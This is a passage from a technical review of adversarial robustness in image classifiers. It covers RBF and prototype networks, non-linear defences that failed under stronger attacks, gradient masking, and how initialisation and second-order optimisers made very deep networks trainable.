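However, the robustness depended on more than successful training. De Alfaro limited the scales to 3 because MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1. When he raised the limit to 10, the network trained with the same substitute gradients was less robust, and it recovered most of the lost robustness only when he added a penalty on its sensitivity to the training objective. The optimisation rule made the network accurate, while the limit or the penalty kept its response from becoming too steep. He compared true and substitute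 gradients only on accuracy, so we cannot tell from that comparison whether the change of rule also affected robustness.

MNIST is also unusually favourable to this unit. If a unit with a scale of 3 is centred on a blank value for a particular pixel, a blank pixel allows a response of 1, while an inked pixel reduces it to $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise the blank pixel to 0.3 and lower the inked one to 0.7, which changes the responses to 0.44 and 0.012. The next layer can still distinguish these. On a purely black-and-white image, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo any change smaller than 0.5. Pixels in photographs take values across the whole range, and small differences between them may carry information that the classifier needs.

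Both sets of experiments used only MNIST and fully connected networks. De Alfaro and his colleagues named convolutional versions as the next step, since those are the natural choice for photographs.

### Distance units in the last layer only

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided most of the training problem by using distance units only at the output. An ordinary convolutional network with two ReLU layers turns the image into ten features, $f(x)$, and the last layer computes a distance to each class $k$:

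$$d_k(x)=\lVert A_k^\top f(x)+b_k\rVert_p^p$$

The network chooses the class with the smallest distance. The matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ are learned, and $p$ is 1 or 2. The design goes back to LeNet-5 (1998), which originally had an RBF output layer. Training it required several tricks to prevent vanishing gradients, and researchers later replaced the RBF layer with softmax.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues changed the loss. For an image of class $y$, theirs is

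$$d_y(x)+\sum_{j\ne y}\max\big(0,\lambda-d_j(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own class, and the others push every wrong class away until its distance is at least $\lambda$. The distances enter the loss directly, without an exponential, so the loss has a constant slope of 1 with respect to $d_y$ and −1 with respect to the distance of any wrong class inside the margin. This resembles the shallow RBF network of 2014, in which a logarithm cancelled the exponential.

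The older LeNet-5 loss, $d_y+\log\big(e^{-\lambda}+\sum_je^{-d_j}\big)$, can be almost zero even when an image is far from its class. If the correct class is at a distance of 100, all the others are at 200 and $\lambda$ is 550, the logarithm is almost exactly −100, which cancels $d_y$. The gradient is then also almost zero, so training barely brings the image closer to its class. With the same architecture and the same optimiser, Adam, one version with Euclidean distances reached 88.1% accuracy on MNIST with the older loss and 98.5% with the new one. The best version of the new network reached 99.2%, slightly more than the 99.1% of the same convolutional network with a softmax output, so a better objective was enough here without a stronger optimiser.

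The network can also reject an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold. Habib Zadeh and colleagues lowered this threshold until accuracy on clean digits fell to 98% or 95%. A rejected clean digit therefore counts as an error, but a rejected adversarial example counts as a failed attack. Robust accuracy as defined earlier would count both as errors. The more lenient rule makes sense if a person can check the rejected inputs, but the results are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracies.

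The rule also favours the network against untargeted attacks, which try only to lower the score of the correct class. These attacks, like the FGSM perturbations in 2014, often move an image away from every class, and the network then rejects it. Targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong class, are a better test. Habib Zadeh and colleagues ran several on the first 100 MNIST test images, trying all nine wrong classes for each image. They used the default settings of Foolbox, a software library of attacks.

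A targeted iterative sign attack succeeded for an average of 3.93 of the nine classes against the distance-based network at the 98% threshold, compared with 1.03 against the ordinary convolutional network. However, the attacks did not share a perturbation budget, and successful attacks on the distance-based network changed the images over three times as much as those on the convolutional network. Training with noisy images reduced the distance-based network's average to 0.76, and tightening the threshold to 95% reduced it to 0.03.

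L-BFGS, a slower attack that searches for small successful perturbations, gives a clearer comparison. The average root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.072 for the distance-based network at the 98% threshold and 0.049 for the ordinary network. Multiplying by $\sqrt{784}=28$ gives L2 lengths of about 2.0 and 1.4. Training on noisy images raised these to 3.2 and 2.1. By this measure, noise helped both networks by a similar factor, although Habib Zadeh and colleagues write that it helps theirs much more than an ordinary one.

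The results suggest that the attack did not always find the smallest perturbation. The average perturbation fell from 0.072 to 0.063 when the threshold was tightened, but tightening the threshold cannot make the same network easier to fool, because any input that passes a strict threshold also passes a loose one. Unless the two averages cover different sets of successful attacks, the attack must have missed some smaller perturbations.

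The experiments suggest a moderate gain in robustness on MNIST. They provide little evidence about training deep RBF networks, because all the hidden layers were ordinary ReLU layers. An attacker can still exploit the near-linear behaviour of $f(x)$ to move an image's features towards another class.

### Symmetric activations in convolutional networks

An earlier attempt had spread Gaussian responses through the network but dropped the comparison with a many-dimensional centre. Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, argued that ordinary RBF units are hard to train in deep networks because each has too many parameters. They kept the usual weighted sum $a$ in each convolutional unit and applied one of two symmetric functions to it:

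$$e^{-a^2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max(0,\,1-|a|)$$

Both suppress unusually large signals, positive or negative, whereas a ReLU passes on any large positive signal. Small changes to many inputs can still add up inside $a$, so the linearity argument applies to these units until the activation function flattens the result.

Zhao and Griffin trained the networks with ordinary SGD but needed batch normalisation to keep the gradients from vanishing. Goodfellow reported in 2017 that batch normalisation had not solved this problem for deep RBF networks. It probably helps more in Zhao and Griffin's networks because it can keep the single number $a$ near the range where the activation has a non-zero gradient. Even so, if $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, about 32% of its values lie outside −1 to 1, where the second function's gradient is exactly zero.

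The best networks also trained on randomly perturbed images and on noisy copies of the average training image, which they learned to label as nonsense. On MNIST, the error rate under attack at $\varepsilon=0.25$ was 7.3%, compared with 93.4% for the unmodified network, while the clean error rate rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. In Zhao and Griffin's CIFAR-10 tests, the modified and unmodified networks had clean error rates of 22.6% and 21.7%, and error rates under attack of 38.8% and 88.5% at $\varepsilon=0.03$, slightly below 8/255.

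This would be a robust accuracy of 61.2%, well above what Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network achieved at about the same perturbation size. Such a good result from a small network without adversarial training needs to be tested with a stronger attack than the single gradient step Zhao and Griffin used. The large regions without a gradient make gradient masking especially plausible, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of robustness.

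### Prototype networks and quadratic neurons

Distance-based output layers have since become common in prototype networks, which classify an image by its similarity to learned examples or parts of examples. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, reviewed 13 such designs and found that nearly all end in some form of RBF network. Several recent ones use dot products instead. Most add this layer to the end of an ordinary deep network, as Habib Zadeh and colleagues did.

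Their own classifier stores patterns $w_k$, called components, and detects each with a strength $D_k(x)=\exp(-\lVert x-w_k\rVert/\sigma_k)$. The score for class $c$ is

$$p_c(x)=\sum_kb_{c,k}\Big[r_{c,k}D_k(x)+(1-r_{c,k})\big(1-D_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_{c,k}$ is the probability that class $c$ requires component $k$ to be present. If $r_{c,k} = 0$, the component's absence counts in favour of the class, as the absence of a closed loop might count in favour of the digit 1. The weights $b_{c,k}$ add up to 1 for each class.

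The model on which Saralajew and colleagues built this classifier often settled in poor solutions during training. It allowed components to be irrelevant to a class and divided the evidence by the total relevance. Multiplying all the relevant probabilities by 0.001 therefore left the score unchanged, and the model could be completely confident on almost no evidence. They removed this freedom by introducing the weights $b_{c,k}$. This dealt with a training problem by changing the optimisation problem, as the loss in the deep-RBF network did.

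The formula also allows a robustness guarantee for the shallow version, which compares the components directly with the input. A simple form of the argument takes three steps:

1. A perturbation of L2 length $\delta$ changes each distance by at most $\delta$, and therefore each $D_k$ by at most $\delta/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest width.
2. Each score is a weighted average of terms that change no faster than $D_k$, so it also changes by at most $\delta/\sigma$.
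3. If the correct class leads by a gap $m$, the attacker has to close the gap by lowering one score and raising another, so no perturbation shorter than $m\sigma/2$ can succeed.

With a gap of 0.3 and a width of 10, no perturbation with an L2 length below 1.5 can change the answer. Saralajew and colleagues derive their own bounds and a loss that optimises robustness, and they extend the guarantee to shallow RBF classifiers in general.

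The guarantee weakens if a deep network computes features first. If that network can enlarge a change in its input by up to a factor of $L$ (its Lipschitz constant), the safe distance shrinks to $m\sigma/(2L)$, and $L$ can be very large for an ordinary deep network. Saralajew and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy for the deep version on several benchmarks, but they prove robustness only for the shallow version.

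Quadratic units remain useful as simple models of non-linear learning. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies backdoors, hidden patterns that make a trained model give an answer chosen by an attacker, with a single quadratic neuron:

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c$$

If the direction $u$ is fixed, training with squared error is a convex problem, as it is for kernel machines. But if $u$ is fixed at random, the neuron behaves like a linear model in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular useful direction. With 784 inputs, the typical cosine between them is about 0.04. The neuron benefits from the quadratic term only if $u$ is learned, which makes the problem non-convex.

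The quadratic term does not necessarily resist attack either. With 784 inputs and entries of $u$ of size 0.05, an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.25 can shift $u^\top x$ by 9.8. Starting from zero, this changes the quadratic term by $48\beta$, while a random perturbation of the same size changes it by only about $0.06\beta$ on average. The attack's effect is 784 times that of random noise, compared with 28 times for a linear unit with the same weights. Although the quadratic term is more non-linear than a weighted sum, it squares one, so it amplifies the small changes that de Alfaro's maximum prevents from adding up.

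## Strongly non-linear defences that failed under stronger attacks

The infinity-norm networks of de Alfaro and his colleagues came with a calculated guarantee. For many other strongly non-linear defences, the only evidence was that existing attacks failed, and researchers often later found attacks that worked. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) pushed a network's units into the flat parts of their response curves. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman and colleagues, 2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) let only the most active units in each layer respond.

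All three groups successfully trained their networks and reported higher accuracy under attack. Other researchers then retested the designs with attacks that could handle unreliable gradients. Brendel and Bethge rebuilt the saturated networks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). Athalye and colleagues included thermometer encoding in the nine defences they tested, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested k-winners-take-all in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The table gives accuracies under attack, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

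| Network | First reported | After retesting | Similar network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid, MNIST | 94.43% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Saturated ReLU, MNIST | 94.59% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | about 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 79.16% | 30% | 47% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 0.16% | 43.6% |

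### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli combined the linearity argument with an observation from biology. Switch-like mechanisms in the branches of a real neuron limit weighted sums to roughly 10 to 100 inputs. To make artificial networks behave more like switches, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_l\sum_i\phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the weighted sum in unit $i$ of layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ is large when the unit is far from a flat part of its response. For a sigmoid unit, $\phi_c$ is the slope, $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$. For a ReLU, $\phi_c(h)=\max(0,h)$, which pushes the unit's output towards zero.

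Adam could train these networks only if the penalty started at zero and grew slowly. For the sigmoid network, $\lambda$ rose to 1.74 in steps of 0.001. The resulting network was highly non-linear, but its clean accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.0%.

Saturation does not necessarily make a network robust, as a single unit can show. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives a weighted sum of 0.4 from 784 pixels, with a mean absolute weight of 0.004. Its output is 0.60 and its slope is 0.24. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.25, the sum can fall by $0.25\times0.004\times784=0.784$ to −0.384, which lowers the output to 0.41.

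Multiplying all the weights and the bias by 100 raises the sum to 40, where the slope is about $4\times10^{-18}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output rounds to exactly 1, so the formula $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ gives a slope of zero. The same change to the pixels now moves the sum to −38.4, and the output drops from 1 to almost 0. The unit still switches at the same place, but the computed gradient is zero and no longer gives a direction towards it.

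Brendel and Bethge found this numerical problem in their rebuilt networks. Ordinary FGSM reduced the sigmoid network's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. The gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM had not changed them. Using a numerically stable estimate of the gradient reduced accuracy to 1.7%.

They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain the original networks would fail in the same way. They did not retest the convolutional version, for which Nayebi and Ganguli had reported 98.45% accuracy under FGSM. Their comment gives no perturbation size, but their ordinary networks did about as badly under FGSM as those in the original study, which suggests the size was similar.

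In the original study, Nayebi and Ganguli ran an iterative attack for up to 30 million steps and still could not make the saturated network classify certain 3s as 7s. The attack they describe has no perturbation budget, so it could have turned the 3 into a real 7, and its failure to do so suggests a problem with the attack.

They also suggested that the saturated networks' weights might help, because a few were very large and many were near zero, which can reduce an attacker's effect even in a linear model. If 784 weights have a combined L2 length of 1, the sum of their absolute values can range from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to 28, when all have the same magnitude. Brendel and Bethge's networks had similarly uneven weights and were still easy to fool, so this effect could not have provided much protection.

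The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says the saturated networks seem to support the linearity argument, but also notes Brendel and Bethge's objection. The retest removes most of that support, because the networks had become much less linear but were about as vulnerable as before.

### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Goodfellow and colleagues, tried to break the network's linear response at the input. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1. The paper reported evidence that this encoding helps networks learn more non-linear decision boundaries.

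But the first layer still adds up its inputs, which are now ones and zeros. Suppose it gives each of a pixel's ten digits a weight of $w/10$. Their weighted sum is a staircase that approximates $wx$. If an attacker moves the pixel by 0.031, it crosses a threshold about 31% of the time, and each crossing changes the sum by $w/10$. The average change is $0.31\times w/10=0.031w$, the same as without the encoding. Over thousands of pixel values, the attacker can therefore shift the total by about as much as before. The network can avoid this by giving the digits unequal weights, but ordinary training does not optimise for resistance to attack.

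The staircase has no useful slope, so Buckman and colleagues had to design an attack for the encoded values. Their attack left a network without adversarial training at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack that reduced this to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget, and concluded that the encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over a standard model.

Here too, the original evaluation contained a sign that the direct attack was too weak. That attack had full access to the encoded, adversarially trained network and should have been stronger than a transferred one, but it left accuracy at about 80%. Adversarial examples made for a different adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%.

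### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues tried to make adversarial examples hard to find, rather than remove them, by making the gradient undefined at points spread densely through the input space. Their activation function keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A sparsity ratio $\gamma$ determines $k$, so with $\gamma=0.1$ a layer of 1,000 units keeps its 100 largest outputs.

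Suppose a layer's outputs are 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, and $k=2$. The next layer receives 3.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. With weights of 1, 4, −4 and 0, it computes $3.0+8.4=11.4$. If a small perturbation lowers the second output to 2.04 and raises the third to 2.06, the third replaces the second as a winner, and the result falls to $3.0-8.24=-5.24$. With ReLUs, the same perturbation would only lower the result from 3.4 to 2.92.

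Xiao and colleagues trained their network with standard methods despite these jumps. They argue that the jumps occur densely as the input changes but only sparsely as the weights change. In a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, different training images activate almost separate sets of units. A small weight update changes the winners for only a few images, so the loss summed over all images remains fairly smooth. Training converged slowly when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or less. They solved this by starting with a larger $\gamma$ and lowering it in small steps, with two passes through the data after each step.

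Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss around a test image consisted of tiny plateaus separated by jumps. Changing the input by as little as 0.1% could cross several of them. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the next one, and standard PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. An attack that averaged the slope over a wider area reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network to 0%. The researchers also suspected that the jumps could create new adversarial examples from images that a smooth network would classify correctly and confidently.

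The original tests used only 20 to 40 attack steps and no restarts. For black-box tests, Xiao and colleagues used adversarial examples made for other networks. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticises the original tests for leaving out attackers who have the training data and can query the model.

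### Why a missing gradient does not make a model robust

These defences can all produce gradient masking. Saturation can also make a network hard to train, because the gradients that SGD needs vanish along with those that an attacker follows, as in the chain of sigmoid units discussed earlier. The attacker can work around this more easily than SGD can, because the attacker changes only one image while the network stays fixed, whereas SGD may have to adjust millions of weights to suit the whole training set, with little to guide it. The attacker can compare the network's outputs at different points, use another model's gradients or measure slopes over longer distances. Goodfellow wrote in his 2018 overview that masking "does not actually make the decision boundary secure". An image is safe only if no perturbation within the budget crosses that boundary, and a zero gradient at the image does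 not show where the boundary is.

The trainer can also avoid the worst of the problem by introducing the non-linearity gradually, as with the saturation penalty and the sparsity ratio. The network can learn to classify the images early in training, while its gradients are still usable. Later training can flatten or break up the response even if an attack within the budget can still cross the decision boundary.

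Averaging can help both training and attacks. In k-winners-take-all networks, summing the loss over many images smooths out the jumps for the trainer, and averaging over many nearby points smooths them out for the attacker. De Alfaro's substitute gradients similarly made his networks easier to train and exposed adversarial examples that attacks using the true gradients had missed.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) argues that making a model less linear helps against attacks that assume linearity, but does not necessarily help it generalise. The paper also showed that a linear model can become more robust without any added non-linearity. For the 2014 task of separating 3s from 7s, Galloway and colleagues trained a logistic regression model with a penalty on large weights, starting from weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7. Under FGSM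 with a budget of 0.25, its error rate was 59%, compared with 99% for the 2014 model, while the clean error rate rose from 1.6% to 4%.

FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, so gradient masking cannot explain this improvement. The model was still easy to fool, but its robust accuracy at this budget rose by about 40 percentage points. None of the retested non-linear defences in the table gained nearly as much over a similar undefended network.

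### Combining the defences with adversarial training

Buckman and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training, as did Xiao and colleagues, and these combinations gave their highest reported accuracies. When retested, both combinations did worse than adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy, while the one Mądry and colleagues trained without encoding kept 47%.

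Accuracy fell much further for k-winners-take-all, to 0.16%. The 43.6% for the corresponding ReLU network comes from Xiao and colleagues' own tests. A stronger attack might have lowered that figure somewhat, but this could hardly explain the whole difference.

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the examples that its training attack can find. If added non-linearity makes that attack fail on many vulnerable images, training does not protect them. Athalye and colleagues attribute the weakness of the encoded network to the relatively weak attack used in its training. Tramèr and colleagues observed the same problem in several of the thirteen defences they examined. They lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, although nearly all the original papers had tried attacks adapted to the defence. Some of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to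 the new one.

Biology has continued to inspire non-linear defences. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) pass images through an encoder before classifying them. The encoder combines sparse representations, random noise and "drastic nonlinearities". They train the defence only on clean images and report CIFAR-10 results competitive with adversarial training.

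Both the noise and the non-linearities can mask gradients, so standard attacks may make this defence look more robust than it is. Popovic and colleagues warn that gradient masking often accounts for much of the apparent robustness of defences based on random noise, and that the usual checks can miss it.

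## How very deep non-linear networks became trainable

Networks with a saturation penalty and k-winners-take-all networks became trainable when researchers introduced the non-linearity gradually. A theory of networks with random weights explains why starting with weak non-linearity helps. In 2014, when SGD failed on Goodfellow and colleagues' deep quadratic models, very deep ordinary networks were also hard to train. In 2018, researchers trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers, mainly by choosing better initial weights. Most of the successful methods keep a network close to linear at the start of training, and a stronger optimiser helps further.

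### How signals pass through a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to an input as it passes through an untrained network. Each layer computes $h^l=W^l\phi(h^{l-1})+b^l$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. The weights are random with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in a layer, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide layer, every entry of $h^l$ is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries roughly follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A single number, their variance $q^l$, describes how large the signal is, and it obeys the recursion

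$$q^l=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z\big)^2\Big]+\sigma_b^2$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. For tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, the variance usually settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers.

The relation between two inputs changes more slowly. If two signals are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of $1-\delta$, the next layer multiplies $\delta$ by the factor

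$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi'\big(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\big)^2\Big]$$

$\chi$ is the weight variance times the average squared slope of the units. When $\chi$ is below 1, any two inputs become increasingly alike, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. When $\chi$ is above 1, nearby inputs drift apart and the network is chaotic.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same factor controls the gradients that SGD uses. If all layers are equally wide, backpropagation multiplies the expected squared gradient by $\chi$ at each layer. Over 100 layers, $\chi=0.9$ multiplies the squared gradient by $0.9^{100}\approx0.00003$, and $\chi=1.1$ multiplies it by $1.1^{100}\approx14{,}000$. The gradient itself shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size in the first case and grows about 117-fold in the second.

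Small errors in the initial weights are enough to cause this. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for half of all random inputs and 0 for the other half, so $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$ and the ideal weight variance is 2. Variances of 1.8 and 2.2 give the two cases above, even though the typical weight is only about 5% too small or too large.

Another obstacle, besides gradient size, is that the last layers of a deep network can receive little usable information about the input. This happens in the ordered phase, where all images produce nearly the same output, and in the chaotic phase, where two similar images produce unrelated outputs. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over a typical depth of $\xi=-1/\ln\chi$ layers, which is 9.5 layers for $\chi=0.9$ and about 100 for $\chi=0.99$.

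Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, or roughly 57 layers for $\chi=0.9$. The limit was much the same for both datasets and for both optimisers, SGD and RMSProp, a relative of Adam. Networks within the limit fitted the training data perfectly, so the deeper ones did not fail for lack of capacity or because of the choice between these two optimisers.

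An experiment with dropout, which switches off random units during training, shows that stable gradients alone don't make a network trainable at any depth. Near $\chi=1$, gradients keep a stable size even with dropout, but two copies of the same image passed through different random subsets of units no longer match, and the mismatch grows with depth. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

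### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Poole and colleagues showed that each layer of an untrained network also multiplies the squared length of a small random change in its input by $\chi$, on average. At $\chi=1$, small random noise therefore reaches the output at about its original strength.

An attacker doesn't choose the direction at random. Near a given input, the network acts like a matrix, its Jacobian $J$, which turns a small input change into an output change. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches different directions. Their mean square is $\chi^L$ after $L$ layers, but the worst case depends on the largest one, $s_{\max}$. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution. For a deep ReLU network with independent normal weights and $\chi=1$,

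$$s_{\max}^2\approx2eL$$

where $e\approx2.718$. With 200 layers, the most sensitive direction is stretched about 33-fold, while a random change keeps its length on average. A value of $\chi$ near 1 thus says little about sensitivity to attack, for the same reason that random noise was so much weaker than FGSM in 2014.

Reducing $\chi$ would make the network less sensitive, but it would also erase the differences between classes. At $\chi=0.9$, a 200-layer network shrinks the squared distance between two similar images to less than a billionth of its original value, whether they differ by an adversarial perturbation or by the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. A classifier needs low sensitivity in some directions and high in others, and $\chi$ can't describe that difference because it is a single average.

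### Dynamical isometry

Pennington and colleagues studied the singular values because they affect training. The error signal travels back through closely related matrices, so if the singular values are very uneven, the signal SGD uses is amplified in some directions and almost lost in others. In the best case, called dynamical isometry, every singular value is close to 1, and the network approximately preserves the length of every small change, whether it travels forward or backward.

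A linear network achieves this exactly if its weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that they only rotate or reflect. With an activation function, the Jacobian becomes

$$J=D^LW^L\cdots D^1W^1$$

where each diagonal matrix $D^l$ contains the slopes of the units in that layer. For ReLUs, about half of these slopes are 0 and half are 1. Each layer therefore blocks half of the directions, and the weights have to be larger to keep the average at 1, so the surviving directions grow. Scaling the signal up or down does not help, because a ReLU's slope depends only on the sign of its input. Even with orthogonal weights, $s_{\max}$ is about 23 after 200 layers.

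Sigmoidal units such as tanh offer a way out. The simplest case is hard tanh, which passes values between −1 and 1 unchanged and is flat outside that range. If $p$ is the share of units in the straight part, then for orthogonal weights and $\chi=1$,

$$s_{\max}^2\approx\frac{1-p}{p}\,eL$$

once the depth is large compared with $p/(1-p)$. For ReLUs, $p$ is always one half. For hard tanh, smaller initial weights and biases shrink the signal, which keeps more units in the straight part. At $p=0.995$, $s_{\max}$ after 200 layers is only about 1.65. The price is that 99.5% of the units start out behaving linearly.

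Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. They compared a tanh network with small initial weights, a tanh network with larger ones and a ReLU network, all with $\chi=1$. They tried both orthogonal and Gaussian initial weights for each network, and trained every version with SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam, tuning the learning rate each time. The small-weight orthogonal tanh network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU network, and the ranking was similar for all four optimisers. For the small-weight tanh network, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights affected learning speed far more than the choice of optimiser.

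Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked when $q^*$ was small but above zero, so a slightly non-linear network was a better starting point than a completely linear one. Networks that started with perfect isometry also preserved it less well during training than networks that started with a little non-linearity.

### Ten thousand layers

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image so that each output depends on a pixel position and its neighbours. On MNIST, a 4,000-layer tanh network with normal weights was still below 60% accuracy after about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal filters and the same weight variance, it reached 95% after about seven passes.

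Nearly all of Xiao, Bahri and colleagues' networks with orthogonal filters reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but test accuracy fell as depth increased. A 2,048-layer network reached about 70%, and the deepest did hardly better than a fully connected network. The researchers attribute this to repeated mixing of neighbouring positions, which erases spatial detail much as repeatedly blurring a photograph does.

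They placed an orthogonal matrix in the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else. At the start of training, each layer then recombines the signals at one position without mixing in signals from neighbouring positions, although it can learn to do so later. With this initialisation, a plain tanh network with 10,000 layers reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST, and networks of that depth reached 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth.

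Adding layers beyond some tens or hundreds did not improve test accuracy. A 50-layer network that did not shrink the images early on reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues therefore suspect that the special components of modern networks not only make training possible but also make the model better suited to images.

### Keeping each unit nearly linear

The most important of these components is the shortcut connection. In a residual network (ResNet), each block adds its output to its input, so the signal can bypass the block. ResNets usually also contain batch normalisation. In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) set out to train plain networks, which have neither, about as fast as ResNets.

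They looked at the whole network instead of a single layer and asked how the similarity of two outputs depends on the similarity of the two inputs. Even with $\chi=1$, a very deep network can map very different inputs to nearly the same output. In an untrained ReLU network with the ideal weight variance, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of $1/\pi\approx0.32$ after one layer and about 0.996 after 100 layers. SGD must then separate classes whose images all have almost the same representation at the final layer.

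Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, replaces the activation function with

$$\hat\phi(u)=\gamma\big(\phi(\alpha u+\beta)+\delta\big)$$

and chooses the four constants from the network's architecture. If $\alpha$ is small, each unit uses only a short piece of its curve, which is almost straight. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997 and tanh(0.2) is 0.197. The constants $\beta$ and $\delta$ select and centre the piece, and $\gamma$ restores the size of the signal. Since a network can absorb such constants into its weights and biases, the set of functions that it can represent stays the same.

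The main conditions are that perpendicular inputs remain perpendicular and that the slope of the whole network's similarity curve at 1 equals a modest number $\zeta$, such as 1.5. In a plain network, this slope is the product of the layers' slopes, so with 100 layers each can have a slope of only $1.5^{1/100}\approx1.004$. This limits how non-linear each unit can be. From inequalities that Martens and colleagues prove, we can calculate that the standard deviation of a unit's slope must be between about 6% and 9% of the slope's root mean square. For an ordinary ReLU, the figure is 71%.

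Moving $\zeta$ closer to 1 makes the initial network more linear, which makes training easier up to a point. If $\zeta$ is too close to 1, training cannot reach non-linear functions at all, and at exactly 1 the network is completely linear. Martens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ReLU shifted so far that its kink lies at $-10^{100}$. A network of such units can represent everything that an ordinary ReLU network can, because suitable biases would undo the shift. But gradient-based training would have to change the parameters by a factor of around $10^{100}$ before the kink had any effect, so in practice it would only find linear functions.

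Deep Kernel Shaping works even with the logistic sigmoid, which normally performs very badly in deep networks, but it is not fully compatible with ReLUs. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, developed a version for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. They choose $\alpha$ so that two perpendicular inputs come out with a similarity of 0.9 or 0.95, however deep the network is. By their formula, a plain network with 100 layers and a target of 0.9 needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.57. Each unit then has slopes of 0.57 and 1, so it bends much less than a ReLU, whose slopes are 0 and 1.

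Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in an untrained network, this bend has the same effect on the similarities between inputs as shortcuts with a suitable weight. Shortcuts therefore seem to help for a similar reason, since they carry part of each signal past the non-linear units.

### What a second-order optimiser adds

Martens and colleagues matched the training speed of ResNets only when they combined shaping with a stronger optimiser. They mostly used K-FAC, which accounts for curvature (how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move).

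Gradient descent can be slow when a loss curves much more in one direction than another, as in $\tfrac12(100a^2+0.01b^2)$. With a step size of 0.02 or more, it never settles because $a$ overshoots. With a step size of 0.01, $a$ reaches its best value in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. A second-order method divides each parameter's gradient by its curvature, which brings both parameters to their best values in one step.

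In a real network, the parameters also interact, so the curvature is a matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates it with two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which are small enough to invert.

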